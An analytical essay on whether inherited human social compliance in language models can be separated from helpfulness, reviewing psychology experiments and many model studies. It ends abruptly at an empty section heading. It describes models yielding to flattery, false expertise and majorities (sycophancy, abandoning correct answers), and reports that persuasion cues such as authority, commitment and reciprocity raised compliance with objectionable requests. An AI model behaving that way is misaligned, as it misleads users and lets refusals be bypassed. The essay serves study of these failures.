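# Can inherited human social compliance be separated from helpfulness in language models?

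## Social compliance in people and the question it raises for language models

People agree more readily to a request when the person asking has done them a favour, holds authority or has just complimented them. Social psychologists have studied these effects since the mid-twentieth century. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, and their answers often shift in similar ways. A model may drop a correct answer because the user mentions a professional title, or praise a weak essay because the user sounds proud of it. Developers want to train out these shifts but keep an assistant that does what people ask, takes correction and treats its users decently. Whether they can do both depends on where the shifts come from and how much they have in common with the qualities worth keeping.

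### Compliance, cooperation and evidence

*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), a review of the psychological literature, defines compliance as acquiescence to a request, spoken or implied. This includes ordinary acts such as passing the salt when asked. Social compliance is the part of compliance that a social cue causes. A social cue is a feature of a message, such as a favour, a title, praise or displeasure, that signals a relationship or a standing and is not itself evidence on the question asked. For a language model, social compliance means a change that such a cue causes in what the model says or agrees to do.

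The word "cause" supplies a test. Make the same request twice, once with the cue and once without, and compare how often the answer is yes:

effect of the cue = P(yes | request and cue) − P(yes | request alone)

Social compliance differs from ordinary cooperation, politeness and learning from evidence. Someone who would have helped anyway is cooperating rather than showing social compliance, however charming the request. Politeness changes the manner of an answer but not its content, as when someone thanks a person warmly for a question and then tells them they are wrong. Learning from evidence does change the content, as social compliance does, but in response to something that bears on whether the content is true.

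It is hard to tell from the outside why someone goes along with others. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given an obviously wrong answer, and some participants went along with the group. Macmillan's textbook chapter *9.1 How Others Influence Our Behavior* attributes this to normative social influence, which stems from the desire to gain approval and avoid disapproval. Asch kept wondering whether all the people who conformed had known their answers were wrong.

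Researchers who study language models call much of this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts support. Two related terms are deference, when an answer moves towards a claim because someone in the prompt asserts it, and capitulation, when a model abandons an answer it has already given because the user objects. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must express a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves; the response must move towards it; and the movement must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or dropping a needed caveat. Warmth and empathy don't count on their own, and neither does revising an answer because of new evidence. They tested the rule in a small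 annotation pilot of 48 items.

Someone who does a model a favour and then asks for something unrelated has expressed no belief for the model to echo. A model could therefore show social compliance without being sycophantic in this sense. Most research on models would not detect this, because it concerns agreement and deference.

### Favours, authority and flattery in people

Dennis Regan ran the standard experiment on favours in 1971. Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), an account by psychology students at the University of Warwick, describes its design and results. Around 80 male students at Stanford rated paintings, each alongside an accomplice of Regan's who posed as another participant. During a break, the accomplice left the room. In one group he came back with two bottles of Coke and gave one to the student, and in another he came back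 with nothing. In a third group, the experimenter gave both men a drink. Later the accomplice asked the student to buy raffle tickets towards a new gym at his old high school.

Students who had received a Coke from the accomplice bought 1.73 tickets on average, compared with 1.08 for those who had received a drink from the experimenter and 0.92 for those who had received nothing. The experimenter group makes the experiment convincing because it shows that a free drink, with whatever good mood it brings, adds only 0.16 of a ticket, while a further 0.65 depends on who gave it. Regan also had each student overhear the accomplice answer a telephone politely or rudely beforehand. Students who heard the polite version bought more tickets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

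Eleven years earlier, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner had proposed that a norm of reciprocity exists in every society. *The Path from Favors to Compliance* (Goei, 2003) quotes the two requirements of its minimal form: "people should help those who have helped them", and they should not injure those helpers. Gouldner distinguished this obligation, which arises from what a particular person has done, from the duties that come with a role, such as a clerk's duty to serve whoever is next in line. The strength of the obligation varies with how badly the recipient needed the help, what resources the giver had and why the giver helped.

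Fear of looking ungrateful explains some of the effect. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) did a small favour for some of 166 undergraduates and then made a request. They told the students either that the favour-doer would find out whether they complied or that he would not. The favour appeared to raise compliance in both cases, and compliance was higher when it was public. People therefore seem to have internalised the norm of returning favours.

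It is less clear what people feel when they repay a favour. The usual answer is obligation, an unpleasant sense of debt. Goei objects that Regan never measured obligation. Regan measured liking, found that it did not explain the extra tickets, and attributed the remainder to obligation. Goei's own experiments, which also used a free soft drink, favoured gratitude, a pleasant feeling that makes people want to give something back. *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008) varied liking and obligation separately and found that they interact, so a sense of debt does little to increase compliance when the recipient dislikes the giver. The behaviour is therefore much better established than its cause, which is a reason for caution when explaining the same behaviour in a language model.

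Gouldner argues that the norm of reciprocity turns selfish motives to the common good, since anyone who wants help later has a reason to give it now, and that it restrains powerful people who could otherwise take without giving back. Lodewijkx notes in *Reciprocity, Norm of*, an encyclopedia entry on Gouldner's idea, that the norm can also help a new relationship start and become stable. Most requests are reasonable. Macmillan's *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, another textbook chapter, argues more generally that the tendency to comply usually serves people well and that trouble comes from the occasional person who sets out to exploit it.

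The classic evidence on obedience to authority comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men came to a laboratory at Yale for what they believed was a study of memory. Each acted as a teacher and had to give a learner in another room an electric shock for every mistake, increasing the voltage in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) went up to 450 volts, many in visible distress. In a later version, in which the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did.

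Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on a place in a hierarchy. Several scholars note that Milgram's experimenter had both, which makes it hard to attribute his results to either. The distinction matters for language models. An expert's word on their own subject is imperfect evidence that deserves some weight, whereas rank provides no such evidence. Deferring to rank is still useful, since most organisations could not run efficiently if every instruction needed justification, but the same habit leads people to carry out orders they should refuse. Cialdini and Goldstein cite personnel managers who discriminated by race when a superior told them to. False experts also influence people, although there is a partial remedy. In one set of studies they review, the best protection against advertisements with sham experts was to show people that such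 an advertisement had just fooled them, then give them simple rules for spotting others.

Flattery is a form of what psychologists call ingratiation, the attempt to get one's way by making oneself liked. In the usual experiment, one person flatters another while an onlooker watches, and both then rate the flatterer. The target tends to give the higher rating. The traditional explanation is that the target wants to believe the praise, while the onlooker, whose self-esteem is not at stake, is more easily suspicious. Liking the flatterer then makes the target more willing to agree to a request. Cialdini and Goldstein add that the target may also feel indebted for the compliment, as they would for a favour, but describe this idea as still untested.

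Shaw's first experiment gives a rough estimate of how much liking someone increases compliance with their requests. A confederate led each of 60 students to a relocated laboratory, asked on the way for help with shelving books, and then bumped into a stranger at the door. When the confederate apologized to the stranger, the odds that the student would come back to help were 4.5 times the odds when the confederate said nothing. Insulting the stranger did not lower compliance, perhaps because some students found it funny. Each group had only 20 students, and the comparison across all three narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

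Favoring people one likes is a useful shortcut among friends, where liking reflects a shared history. It works poorly with strangers, who can show signs of friendship without that history. Researchers have tried all seven of Cialdini's persuasion principles, including reciprocity, authority and liking, on language models.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and the stages matter because social compliance could enter at any of them.

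First the model learns to predict text. Developers cut a vast collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Formally, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. Nothing in this formula refers to truth or to helping anyone. The result is a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may supply an answer, or it may supply four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

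Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests with good responses, written by people or other models, and continue training with the same loss as in pretraining, usually counting only the response tokens. The model learns the format of a conversation and the general character of the responder.

Preference training comes next. For a single request the model produces two or more responses, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. In the common version a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r so that the scores reproduce the judges' choices:

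P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When response A leads by one point, judges pick it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the ranked pairs. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning on math or programming problems, where a program checks the answer, so judges' preferences don't affect the result.

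### Inherited or added

On one account, models inherit social compliance from human text. Novels, letters, forums and transcripts are full of people who return favours, defer to doctors and soften towards those who praise them. A model that predicts such text well must assign a higher probability to "of course" after a favour than after a snub. If this pattern carries over to its own conversations, the model will, without being trained to, comply as people do.

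The rival account is that developers add the behaviour when they train the model to be an assistant. People, or models trained on people's choices, judge the assistant's responses, and people like to hear that they are right. If they pick the agreeable response slightly too often, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant learns to agree.

The accounts make different predictions. If social compliance is inherited, base models should already show it, for favours as well as for opinions, since human text contains plenty of both. If preference training adds it, base models should show little, and the change should appear late and be strongest for whatever judges reward. Judges probably reward agreement with the user, but they rarely have occasion to reward repaying a favour, because users seldom do a chatbot favours. Researchers can check the timing by giving the same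 prompts to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

A combination is also possible. Human text includes both blunt and deferential people, so a base model may learn from it to continue a conversation in either voice, and later training may determine which voice the assistant uses by default. If so, a developer could change the default by rewriting the instructions to judges, whereas a regularity learned from most of the written record may be much harder to change.

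### The objection to "sycophancy"

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) think the field is wrong to call language models sycophantic. A sycophant flatters somebody important to gain an advantage. They trace the term back to the Greek *sykophantēs*, a malicious informer in Athens, and find that it has always named a person acting for a purpose. They argue that a language model cannot be a sycophant because it has no interests and no idea of advantage, although its developers can be sycophants in the full sense. They also worry that calling models sycophantic leads people to blame the model's character and teach it not to flatter, when they should be looking at the rewards that encouraged flattery. They would instead call models complacent, meaning that they tend to leave the user's claims unchallenged because training data, reward signals and product design all favour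 agreement.

They are right that "sycophantic" suggests a motive, and the behaviour alone doesn't establish one. But their substitute, "complacent", also describes a state of mind, self-satisfaction, and it fits a model that lets an error pass much better than one that lavishes praise on a bad poem or reverses a correct answer. We can keep the familiar word without implying a motive by using the definition given earlier, under which a response is sycophantic if it agrees, praises or validates beyond what the facts support, whatever produced it. "Social compliance" does make a claim about causes, that the cue changed the answer, but it also leaves open whether anything in the model resembles wanting to please.

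### What training would have to leave intact

Helpfulness includes doing the task, accepting justified correction, and treating the user considerately, and a crude attempt to remove social compliance could damage any of these. Researchers use the term "warranted updating" for revising an answer because new information justifies it. A model that never changed an answer would score perfectly on a test of capitulation but would be useless to anyone who had found a real mistake. Consideration includes what psychologists call receptiveness, which means answering in a way that shows engagement with the other person's view without adopting it.

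Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chat and asks how much notice she has to give. The lease's only clause on notice requires two months, and the assistant tells her so. She replies that the assistant is wrong, that she has been a letting agent for twenty years, and that the notice period is one month.

An ideal assistant keeps its answer. She may know from experience what leases usually require, but that doesn't change what this clause requires. The assistant quotes the clause, acknowledges that one month may well be the rule in leases she has handled, and asks whether she and the landlord signed anything later. It doesn't apologise for a mistake it hasn't made. Switching to one month would be unsupported yielding, which means giving up a correct answer under pressure without new evidence.

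Now she pastes in a later amendment, signed by both parties, that changes two months to one. The ideal assistant changes its answer at once and names the amendment as the reason. If the amendment concerned a different flat or lacked the landlord's signature, the assistant would point that out instead of changing its answer.

The two replies deserve such different treatment because one is much stronger evidence than the other. Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of two months once the assistant has read the lease. The job title is weak evidence for one month, because experienced agents perhaps dispute a wrong reading twice as often as a right one. That brings the odds to 99 to 2, so two months is still about 98%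 likely. A signed amendment might be 10,000 times more likely to turn up if the true answer is one month. On its own, it moves the odds to 99 to 10,000, and the probability of two months falls to about 1%. An ideal assistant changes its view as far as the evidence warrants, which for a bare title in this case is hardly at all. The title would deserve more weight if the agent were reporting something her work had taught her about the disputed point, so an experimenter measuring social compliance needs a title that has no such bearing.

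Suppose the amendment in this example had existed all along, and the assistant had switched to one month on hearing the job title. It would have reached the right figure by luck, but Li and colleagues would still count the switch as sycophancy, because their proposed definition requires only that deference displaced independent judgement, not that the final answer is false. A test that scores only the final answer would miss this sycophancy.

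### Three meanings of "separable"

Whether social compliance can be separated from helpfulness is several questions, which may have different answers.

Separability across models is the weakest claim. It holds if some model shows one behaviour without the other, for example by keeping its answer despite the letting agent's title but changing it in response to the amendment. One such model proves that the combination is possible, but doesn't show a developer how to produce it. Models differ in size, data and much else, and the better one may keep its answer simply because it is more accurate on the subject.

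Developers need separability by training, which holds if an intervention on a model reduces the effect of social cues without changing task performance, warranted updating or considerate treatment. To show this, researchers need to measure all four on the same model before and after the intervention. A drop in capitulation alone could also mean that the model had become less willing to change its answers for any reason.

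The two behaviours are separable in mechanism if they depend on different components inside the network, so that a researcher could disable the parts that respond to a title and leave the parts that respond to a document working. Separate components would help to explain why training succeeded, but training could succeed without them. A network might use one shared component for every kind of disagreement and still learn, from enough examples, to use it differently when the user offers a reason. Even if the components are separate, ordinary training might still change more than the intended one.

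Each of these claims can be true for one cue but not another. For example, a method that stops a model from yielding to titles may not change how it responds to a favour, and only a test with favours would show that.

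## Experiments with reciprocity, authority and flattery

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested favours, authority and flattery on the same language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026). They used the seven principles of persuasion that Robert Cialdini, a co-author, drew from research on people. They found that each principle made models more likely to grant requests that developers train them to refuse.

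### Seven principles on three models

The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. The researchers chose six versions of one kind of objectionable request, all of which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. For each of seven principles, they wrote a pair of prompts similar in length, tone and context, one with the principle and one without. They ran each of the 252 combinations of model, version, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model then graded every reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73.

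Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, an odds ratio of about 1.9. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of them.

| Principle | What the cue signals | Without the cue | With the cue | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | the requester is an eminent expert | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | the model has already granted an easier request | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
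| Liking | the user admires the model | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | the user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | time is short | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Social proof | other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | the requester and the model belong together | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |

The researchers picked borderline requests, so the 16-point rise applies to requests that the models already answered inconsistently. The same cues may have no effect when a model refuses a request every time.

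In a pilot a year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the group held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model without a reasoning step, and persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, concludes that newer models appear harder to sway, and quotes Meincke as saying he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. Reasoning may partly explain the smaller effect, since the newer models' written reasoning sometimes identified the flattery as an attempt at persuasion, and people resist a tactic better once they notice it. But the pilot also used easier requests and different prompts, and the main study never ran its models with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from these two studies how much reasoning helped.

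### What the comparisons isolate

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, which would put commitment first and reciprocity last. Compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57% because each principle had its own setting, and a gain from 19% is hard to compare with a gain from 54%. Scarcity added nine points and liking added seven, but both multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Each principle was tested in 18,000 conversations, but these all used the same way of putting that principle into practice, so they measure the effect of that version very precisely and provide little evidence about how another version would do.

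In the reciprocity comparison, the user gave the model something useful in both prompts but put more effort into it in one. The pilot used the same kind of contrast, and compliance with the milder of its two requests rose from 12% to 23% when the favour had taken more effort. The greater effect of the more laborious favour fits Gouldner's account of the norm, in which the strength of the obligation depends on the circumstances of the gift. But neither study has a condition without any favour, or one like the group in Regan's experiment that got its drinks from the experimenter, so we don't know what a favour does to a model or whether it matters who did it.

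The prompts in the authority comparison changed who was asking. This matters when a request is risky, because a recognised specialist is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate use for the answer. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from an inference about purpose, though an unreliable one, since anyone can type a famous name. Praise carries no such information, which makes liking the purest social cue of the three. However, the control prompt replaced the praise with another remark, so the seven-point difference measures the effect of praise relative to that remark.

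Commitment had the largest effect, which can be explained without social psychology. The conversation already contained an example of the model granting a related request, and language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text.

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human responses to persuasion without any human experience behind it. All seven cues moved compliance in the same direction as they do in people, which is some evidence for this, although the pilot's report mentions that other ways of implementing the principles gave varied results. The evidence would be better if the cues' effects also grew and shrank under the same conditions as they do in people. For example, people comply more after a favour when the giver will find out whether they did, but the study did not vary such conditions. The door-in-the-face effect,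 in which people who have refused a large request become readier to grant a smaller one, does not carry over to models in general. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that the same sequence raised compliance in some model families and lowered it in others.

Meincke and colleagues think the models learned this behaviour from human text and that human feedback then strengthened it. They called this speculation in 2025, and the larger study adds no evidence for it. All three models had gone through both pretraining and later training, and their developers do not release weights or checkpoints, so the study could not compare the models before and after later training. Its results are consistent with the behaviour being inherited from human text or added by later training. The similarity between three companies' models doesn't settle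 the question either, because all three companies train on human writing and then train for helpfulness.

### Experts on factual questions

Questions with a known answer avoid the complication of the requester's purpose, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question had nine versions. One had no hint, four added a line endorsing the right answer, and four added a line endorsing a wrong one. Within each group of four, the endorser's standing increased from one version to the next, in medicine from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

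Answers generally shifted more as the endorser's stated expertise rose. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical exam questions right without a hint. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, 3 when a third-year student did, 9 when a chief resident did, and 36 when a physician did. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. With two of Google's Gemma models, a first-year student's endorsement of the right answer lowered accuracy on the same questions by 8 or 9 percentage points, so a beginner's support apparently made these models less likely to choose an answer.

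Two features of the design limit what these results can show. First, unaided accuracy on the algebra questions ranged from 18% to 36%, which isn't far from guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer ought to follow a professor, and it loses nothing it knew if the professor is wrong. Second, Mammen and colleagues read each answer straight from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write anything first. Their conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others is therefore based on answers given without that reasoning.

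*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) started from higher baseline accuracy and varied the kind of source as well as the number of sources. It asked four models yes/no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics, and told them that one, three, five or nine friends of the user, human experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave it too in 37% of cases, compared with 16% when the nine were language models. The figures were 39% and 16% for general reasoning, and 64% and 39% for ethics. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, because they got about 11% of the reading questions wrong without seeing anyone else's answer.

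In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their original answer. On reading questions, they changed it 7% of the time when the person was an expert and 4% when the person was a friend. Of these changes, 91% went towards the expert when there was one. When the person was a friend, only 40% went towards the friend and the rest went towards the other model.

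Percentages of changed answers hide how far a source moved a model that didn't change its answer. Two quantities measure this directly. A model's lead is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one before anyone suggests anything, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

lead = log [P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)], without the suggestion

push = lead without the suggestion − the same log-odds with it

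If the model picks the more probable of the two answers, it switches when the push toward the suggested answer (the increase in its log-odds) exceeds the original answer's lead. Bajaj and Tiganj could get the probabilities for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On reading questions, the average push from a wrong answer was 2.3 when it came from nine friends, 3.7 from nine language models and 8.0 from nine experts. A push of 8.0 multiplies the odds on the suggested answer by about 2,900, enough to overturn an answer that the model had given a probability of 99.9%.

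That may be a response to evidence rather than capitulation to a title. A push is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The push measured for nine experts corresponds to a ratio of about 2,900, which is what their unanimous answer to a yes/no question would have if they judged independently and each was right 71% of the time. For nine friends, the measured push corresponds to people who are right 56% of the time. Bajaj and Tiganj made the sources right on a random half of the questions, and they argue that any shift must therefore reflect the label and not real reliability. This is true of the experiment as a whole, but the model saw each prompt separately and could not discover that these experts were guessing. Bajaj and Tiganj themselves accept that models may have learned that experts are usually right, or may have learned to go along with cues that call for deference.

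### The label alone

An experimenter can tell the two readings apart by giving the model the evidence, so that an expert's word adds little, and then varying only whether the source is called an expert. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) did this with 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, the experimenters told it that another AI assistant disagreed and, in one condition, that this assistant specialised in the field. GPT-4o mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when it was called a specialist, so most of the yielding happened even without the title.

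In their cleanest test, both dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. The specialist label raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points in GPT-4o mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, it added between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The increase was not statistically significant in any one of these models, but the pooled increase of 2.0 points was. The label therefore has an effect on its own, but it is far smaller than the drops that Mammen and colleagues found, which also include the effect of hearing any contrary answer.

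The models also responded to remarks about the source's reliability. When Tang and Lin added that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%, and the other four models tested also changed fewer. Mentioning a good track record made all five change more answers. Purely reflexive obedience would not obviously depend on such remarks, so these results favour the view that models treat expertise as a sign of reliability, though they don't show that models weigh it correctly.

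Tang and Lin also worked out when changing one's mind pays. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the model changes right answers and *b* the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In the test with identical arguments, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8%. Facing the specialist, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers, which looks like openness to correction, and 27.7% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by almost 20 points, because it had so many more right answers to lose. This explains how a model can discriminate in the proper direction and still end up worse off for listening.

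The label doesn't always do harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers for the specialist than for the anonymous assistant, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher with the specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 changed more answers under the label in the main experiment, but only because of the legal questions, and its accuracy hardly changed.

Language models can defer to sources other than people or assistants. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their previously correct trivia answers when a note attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. "Verified" is an explicit claim of reliability, so a large effect is less surprising than it would be for a job title. The note also misled the models more often than a user's own assertion did, which is a reason to measure deference to sources and agreement with users separately.

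All of these experiments vary the source's expertise, and where rank also varies, it rises with expertise, as from medical student to chief resident to physician. Milgram's experimenter had both expertise and the power to command. None of these experiments tests the power to command separately from expertise, even though that power provides no evidence about the answer.

### Majorities

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, compared pressure from one authoritative user with pressure from three agents who all gave the same wrong answer. Across 15 models, those that yielded more to the single user also tended to yield more to the group. Zhang and Chen describe the relationship as strong and attribute both behaviors to one underlying susceptibility. The correlation supports a weaker conclusion, because it accounts for only 31% of the variation between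 models, and some of that could come from differences in how well the models knew the material.

Zhang and Chen then described compliance as a competition between a social signal and the model's own knowledge, and tested this on three small open models. A straight line through the two quantities separated compliance from resistance with 86% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, 90% for InternLM3-8B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this accuracy is nearly guaranteed by arithmetic, since a model that picks the likelier of two answers must switch when the social signal favours the suggested answer by more than the original answer's lead. But they measured the social signal a little differently, as the rise in the suggested answer's raw score, so the line could have failed, and it misclassified 27% of the cases for Llama.

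Their results on confidence are more informative. InternLM3 almost never yielded when the probability of its preferred answer exceeded that of the wrong one by more than 60 percentage points. Qwen2.5 still followed an insistent majority more than 60% of the time when it was close to certain. These measurements can mislead because similar probabilities near 100% can hide large differences in confidence. Against a single alternative, an answer held at 99% has a log-odds lead of 4.6, and one held at 99.99% has a lead of 9.2. Pressure that shifted the log-odds by 6 toward the alternative would overturn the first but not the second. Even so, the Qwen2.5 results show that a model can have the right answer, with little apparent doubt, and still give the wrong one because three others did.

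### Returning cooperation in games

Most experiments on reciprocity use games instead of favours. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating in one round may lead the other player to cooperate in later rounds.

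Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play this and 37 other games against each other and against fixed strategies. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play only once. A high rate, however, isn't reciprocity. A player who always cooperates returns nothing, because it would have done the same for a cheat. The measure of reciprocity has the same form as the measure of a social cue's effect:

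reciprocity = P(cooperate | partner just cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner just defected)

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated strongly, cooperating 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash did too (83.6% and 0.3%). GPT-5 mini rarely cooperated in either case (10.5% and 2.8%), and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation.

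The distinction matters for studies that report only how much models cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with people. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. The prompt specified that the partner would change, so those models can't have been repaying anyone in particular. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which reviews earlier research, also reports that models cooperate more than people, but that GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection.

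The final round of a game with a known length separates repaying a partner from investing in future cooperation, because no rounds remain. People still cooperate in that round 10% to 20% of the time. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in about 56% of tenth and final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to zero. Gemini's cooperation looks like a way to secure the partner's next move, whereas the Claude models' persistence could reflect something more like a norm. Affonso points out that it could also reflect a failure to think ahead about the last round.

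Cooperation varied more by developer than by model size, reasoning ability or generation. It also changed within companies, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that the developer was the strongest correlate of whether cooperative or aggressive strategies prevailed in simulated populations. Developers pretrain on much the same human writing, so differences this large suggest that later training can change what models learned from it. This evidence is only circumstantial, since companies also differ in model design and data selection.

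### Trust and reputation

The trust game comes closer to a favour. One player sends some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. People return 37% on average. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested what 20 models predict the receiver will do. They showed a model five past exchanges, asked what share the receiver would return next, generated five new exchanges from its answer, and repeated this 30 times. Each round carries over so little information that the answers settle on what the model would predict without evidence. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, and GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted smaller returns.

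These are predictions about a player, and a language model might predict repayment accurately without repaying anything itself. Yan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 play the receiver. A statistical model using GPT-4.1's elicited expectations predicted its returns with a correlation of 0.82, but the same model with no particular expectations reached 0.79. Most of the predictive power came from the one past exchange that GPT-4.1 saw before deciding, and very little came from its general view of how people repay.

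Other researchers have asked models to judge reciprocity between third parties. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation and gain a good reputation by helping, so someone other than the person they helped may return the favour. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on how observers judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) put 43,200 short cases to 21 models. Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but some of them condemned anyone who refused, while others excused the refusal. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to a norm called stern judging, under which people ought to refuse to help a bad person.

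These differences affect how much a population cooperates. In a simulated population where everyone shares the same information about reputations, Pires and colleagues found about 96% cooperation under stern judging, 75% when observers excuse a refusal to help a bad person, and 51% when they condemn every refusal. When individuals formed their own private opinions of each other, Llama 3.3 70B's norm did worst, with almost no cooperation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* and found that when models had more social information, they moved towards punishing others by withholding cooperation.

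### Repaying a favour and returning a move

When Llama 3.3 70B was used as a judge in one line of research, it favored helping good people and refusing bad ones, but as a player in another, it cooperated more with partners who had just defected. Different prompts and measures may explain some of this discrepancy, but a model's judgments about reciprocity are a poor guide to its behavior.

The games and the persuasion study, which share two models, show a similar mismatch. In the games, Gemini 3 Flash returned cooperation in most rounds and GPT-5 mini in about one round in ten. If complying after a favour came from the same tendency, favours should have barely affected GPT-5 mini's compliance. Yet Meincke and colleagues report higher compliance for every principle, including reciprocity, in every model, including GPT-5 mini. These results make it unsafe to predict one behaviour from the other,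 but two models are too few to establish that the tendencies are separate. The persuasion study also compared only larger favours with smaller ones, and a small rise in one model may be noise.

There are also reasons to expect the two to differ. In a repeated game, returning cooperation earns points, and a model can work this out from the rules without having learned any norm about gratitude. Its partner's last move also helps predict the next one, so responding to it is partly learning from experience. A user who does a model a favour and then asks for something unrelated offers it no future gain and no information about whether the request is a good one, so if the model complies more, only the favour can explain it.

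Regan's experiment could be adapted to test this properly. One group of prompts would include a favour from the user, a second the same benefit from someone else, and a third no benefit. Every prompt would end with the same harmless request, one that the model sometimes declines. Comparing compliance in the first two groups would show whether it depends on who did the favour. For now, the main evidence that language models repay favours is a seven-point difference between a favour that took effort and one that took less.

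## Compliance measured at each stage of training

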